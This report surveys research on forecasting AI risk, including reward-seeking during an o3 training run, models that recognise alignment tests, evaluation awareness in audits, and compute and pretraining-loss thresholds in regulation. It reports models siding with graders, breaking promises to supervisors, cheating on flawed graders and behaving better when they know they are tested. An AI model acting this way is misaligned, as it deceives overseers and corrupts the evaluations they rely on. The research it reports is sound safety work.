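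Truthfulness improved because developers changed what they rewarded, while hindsight neglect disappeared because models acquired a second skill that overrode the first. A forecaster who looked only at the scores would have seen them fall in both cases, and could not have known that a new training method would reverse one decline and greater capability would reverse the other.

### Random errors and consistent ones

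More recent work asks what kind of errors remain as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures a model's consistent errors, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. An AI that pursued the wrong goal would make consistent errors and score near 0, while one that failed at random would score near 1.

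Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned or acted for longer. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones but less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

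Suppose that as a model's size N grows, bias² falls as B × N^(−β) and variance falls as V × N^(−ν), where B, V, β and ν are constants. Then

incoherence = 1 / (1 + (B/V) × N^(ν − β))

If bias falls faster than variance (β is larger than ν), the share of error due to variance approaches 1, and nearly all the remaining errors of a very large model are random. Bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions, and also in small models that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate a simple optimization program. They conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

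This conclusion extrapolates a trend, and they acknowledge that they did not study its cause. They also note that it depends on training rewarding the right answer, as it did in their tasks. If developers reward the wrong thing, the bias includes an error that doesn't shrink as models grow, so incoherence falls towards 0 instead of rising towards 1.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this kind of consistent error. In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that does what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the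 developers intended.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(leadership prefers single), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

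A positive result means the model favours the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of four sets of tasks it gave a false positive for a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices among those three changed much less. The increase was strong on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two, and Højmark and colleagues can't explain why.

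Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early in the run | Late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Early in the training run, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled a model's odds of breaking a promise. Late in the run, the same belief multiplied those odds by 68. If researchers had tested only models that believed honesty would be rewarded, they would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and thought that training was making the model more honest.

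Because the experiment changes the model's beliefs directly, it is good evidence that those beliefs affect its behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the effect is weaker because it comes from a single run of one model. Højmark and colleagues expect the effect to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost any task.

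*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task at most 1,000 times, but it can reinforce the habit of guessing what the grader wants up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, the limit for the trick falls to 10, while the limit for the habit stays at 10,000. More varied training therefore favors reward-seeking, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. In the model, the boundary where reward-seeking takes over is roughly a straight line when task variety and the initial frequency of the reasoning are both plotted on logarithmic scales. So each time the reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor makes up for it.

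The mathematical model describes a mechanism rather than a trend. Unlike the four stages of o3, it gives forecasters a reason to expect a particular change when a developer alters its training. Developers could test this mathematical model by training two AI models with equal compute, one on a few kinds of task and one on many. The mathematical model doesn't include a hazard threshold, so it can't predict how much reward-seeking would be dangerous.

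Developers may also be able to make models' tendencies better. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved models' behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover. It is unclear why the models improved. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model in which situations good behaviour earns a reward.

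### Low risk because of limited capability

Because current models' tendencies are so uncertain, their limited capability has become an important reason to consider them safe. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

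The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but removed nothing.

A rough formula shows why the argument from limited capability gets weaker over time. Let m be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, c the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Then

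risk = m × c × s

If m is 10%, s is 50% and c is 1%, the risk is 0.05%. If only c changes, rising to 50%, the risk is 2.5%, 50 times as high. While c is small, the risk is small even if m and s are large, so a good safety record then is weak evidence about either. But s may rise with c, because a more capable model is better at evading its monitors.

The argument that risk is low because models lack dangerous capabilities already seems to be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to keep control. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

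### Tests that models recognize

As models become more capable, the case for safety has to rely more on evidence that they behave well, and that evidence is getting harder to collect. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR's *Notes*, they found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Such a model might behave well on the alignment tests and still show its full ability on the capability tests, so the capability results would not reveal a problem with the alignment results.

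Suppose a model recognizes a fraction q of the alignment tests, and misbehaves at a rate r when it recognizes a test and u when it doesn't. The rate that testers measure is

q × r + (1 − q) × u

If a model misbehaves in 7% of the tests it recognizes (r) and 34% of those it doesn't (u), the measured rate falls from 29% to 12% as the share of tests it recognizes (q) rises from 20% to 80%. This looks like an improvement, but the model behaves no better when it does not recognize a test.

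Those two rates come from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
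| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

From one version to the next, cheating fell by 40% without the line about the test and by 87% with it. The newer model probably did improve, but more than half of the 87% drop depends on telling it about the test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, though it had hardly cheated in most of the environments designed to elicit cheating.

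Anthropic's measurements suggest that the problem of evaluation awareness is growing. The company uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which a model treats an audit as a test and this affects a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so outsiders can't correct the audit results for it.

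### From one training method to the next

Suppose that among models trained with one method, a risk-relevant property P changes with capability C as

P = a + b × C

A forecaster who uses this line for models trained with a new method assumes that a and b stay the same. For hacking, this assumption held fairly well through the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, because hacking uses much the same skills as programming. The line could fail only if a new method improved one but not the other. For truthfulness, the assumption failed because the new method rewarded different answers. A correlation between capability and a tendency should carry over only if the new method rewards the same behaviour as the old one, and a forecaster can't tell that from capability scores.

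Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models and partly on an examination of the processes the company used to train the new ones. The first argument depends on the second, because a good record with earlier models is real evidence about the next if the training was similar, but much weaker evidence if the company changed what it rewards. The report also lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

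Steel advised extrapolating from rats to humans by comparing them at the stages where they probably differ. For AI, this means comparing which behaviours training rewards and how varied the training tasks are. A developer could also use Højmark's method partway through its first run with a new technique, and change the rewards if the model is starting to side with the grader.

A developer would have to keep testing, though. Early in the o3 run, a model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of only 16 percentage points in how often it broke a promise. A developer who stopped testing then could easily have missed the 78-point difference that came later.

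## Safety limits tied to compute or pretraining loss

Repeated testing is slow and depends on the developer's cooperation, so lawmakers have looked for a simpler, numerical sign that a model might be dangerous that they can write into law. So far they have mostly chosen training compute, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss. Either measure works only if it still tracks danger after developers change their methods.

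### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing one.

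President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³, which suggests the drafters thought even a small model could be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California used the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on the most advanced models.

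Compute appealed to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For a standard language model it is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Scaling laws also gave regulators a rough idea of how capable the finished model would be.

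The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion and came out two years earlier. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute, by letting it use tools or reason step by step. Hooker recommended thresholds that move as the field changes, and indexes that combine compute with other signs of risk.

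### The thresholds in late 2026

Events since then have largely supported Hooker. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the leading ones, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this count already includes reinforcement learning, so lawmakers can't fix the problem by adding that stage to the total.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute.

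When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 are worth 6³, or 216, times as much as in late 2023. To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold F₀ would have to fall to

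F₀ / 6^t

after t years. After three years, 10²⁶ becomes about 5 × 10²³, not much more than GPT-3 used in 2020. Anthropic's tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress at that rate.

Whether a threshold should fall this fast depends on its purpose. A law against a fixed danger, such as a model helping someone make a virus, has to cover smaller and smaller training runs. But if a law is meant only for the leading models, a very low threshold would needlessly burden many small developers whose models are far behind.

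backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centers. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than its planners thought, someone could train one in secret. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest to exceed 10²⁶. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 used three times that amount, and that newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. Those are guesses, but even on his figures the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold within a year.

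### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss avoids one weakness of compute, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

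According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he chose loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as quickly as benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of abilities that no test has revealed yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

Pretraining loss also affects how well one safeguard works. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining can do much more without writing any reasoning down. A limit on loss would therefore limit how much a model can work out unseen. It would not address the two other causes he gives, which are that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that they increasingly mix it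 with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.

Pachocki concedes four difficulties with the proposal:

- Companies' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss figure isn't tied to any test of what a model can do, so it gives little guidance on which precautions to take.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The first problem looks solvable. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on the same texts and corrected for how each model splits text into tokens. The main result hardly changed whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

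Companies would have to agree on a limit quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and by November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732, close to the 0.7 at which Pachocki expects the next major capabilities. OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate of decline, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier rate.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

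One is that it misses progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also raise the measured pretraining loss without weakening the final model. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. A company might do these things without intending to evade the limit. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by letting it rise.

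Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. A subtler change would be harder to notice. Suppose an easily predicted symbol makes up 0.5% of a text, and a developer cuts the probability that the model gives it to 1/64. Each occurrence then adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits of surprise, so the average loss rises by

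0.005 × 6 = 0.03 bits

If OpenAI measures loss in bits, that is about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger unreleased model. Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see whether the loss falls back. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

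Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks would be more dangerous. They could start from smaller base models and train them much harder afterwards, or even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in what one of them rewards can teach a model to chase a high score. Kaplan says that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes a similar risk, in which a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals learns to bend its apparently good values to reach them.

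Kaplan cites misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models as evidence that better pretraining helps. The models went through later training together, and lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which could account for its lead. The comparison suggests that a stronger base model behaves better after similar later training, but the argument also depends on whether a weaker one behaves worse when it gets more reinforcement learning, which the comparison doesn't test.

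Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, but he replies that better pretraining will also improve the models that monitor them. He and Pachocki therefore agree that both stages of training carry risks, though their published evidence doesn't settle which stage's risks are greater.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements made after training. One is a broad capability score such as the ECI. Others would track how well a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much humans still take part in that research.

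He thinks a capability score is harder to game because a company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results. That argument is weaker for models used only inside the company, because they have no customers to lose. Outside evaluators would have to check such models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

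These measures could also support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a number of days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable AI. The wait would give evaluators time to test the model before it speeds up research. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Outsiders can check a delay without agreeing on how to measure capability, but they need to know when training starts.

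### Unused progress behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, analyze a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, under which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would help, though less than some other ways of slowing AI down.

Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better pretraining algorithms without using them. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and the limit lasts *t* years, a company that drops the limit can immediately train with *a^t* times as much effective compute, even on the same chips. If *a* is 6, that is a jump of about 2.4-fold after six months and 36-fold after two years. Someone who never agreed to a limit could make the same jump by stealing the algorithms. The real jumps would probably be smaller, because researchers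 couldn't test their ideas in the largest training runs and would have less reason to look for better algorithms.

Nearly every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. If companies move chips from capabilities research to safety research, they can move them back. If they delay releases, stronger models accumulate inside the company. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that less unused progress builds up.

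They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build still more capable AI without breaking the limit.

### Measures that people respond to

Forecasters can use pretraining loss because companies usually improve pretraining and later training at the same time, so a model with lower loss tends to be more capable. A limit on loss gives companies a reason to improve later training without lowering loss, which would make loss a less reliable measure of capability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, and a form of the Lucas critique.

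In Ivanov's figures, the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 ECI points a year. Of these, 6.9 points came at constant pretraining loss and 6.4 came with better pretraining. If some danger begins 20 points above today's best model, models would reach it in about 1.5 years at the full rate. If a limit stopped all further progress in pretraining, and gains at constant loss continued at the same rate, they would take about 2.9 years.

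| What companies do with the effort they had put into pretraining | Growth per year | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit, so nothing changes | 13.3 points | 1.5 years |
| Move it to later training, where it is fully as productive | 13.3 points | 1.5 years |
| Move it to later training, where it is half as productive | 10.1 points | 2.0 years |
| Stop it | 6.9 points | 2.9 years |

Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure the estimate would hold once companies could improve only later training. They might improve it faster because they put more effort into it, or more slowly because it depends on better base models. We can't tell which from past data, since no company has yet worked under such a limit.

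A company can stay under a compute limit by finding better algorithms, under a loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning, and under a capability limit by hiding what a model can do. Regulators can check compute before training begins, but loss only after pretraining and capability only after the later stages of training. Better indicators of danger therefore tend to be available later, when the company has already built the model.

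Chip export rules illustrate both the problem and a possible remedy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which had much the same computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government changed the rule to cover the A800 too.

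Larsen and colleagues defend a limit on loss on similar grounds. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard. They also argue that unused progress makes a limit harmful only if the faster growth after the limit ends outweighs the time gained. Companies might lift the limit gradually or never. The time could be valuable if researchers used it to improve monitoring, which is the purpose of Pachocki's milestones.

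This defence doesn't require knowing the loss at which danger begins. Larsen and colleagues think AI development should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. The difficulty of inferring particular dangers from loss is therefore less of a problem for them than for someone who wants to act only when a specific danger is near.

Limits also have to be revised quickly enough to keep up with the technology. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, but California's 10²⁶ figure dates from 2023. Companies could revise a voluntary limit faster, but they could also abandon it more easily. Larsen and colleagues support the limit provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and Pachocki did not say who that would be.
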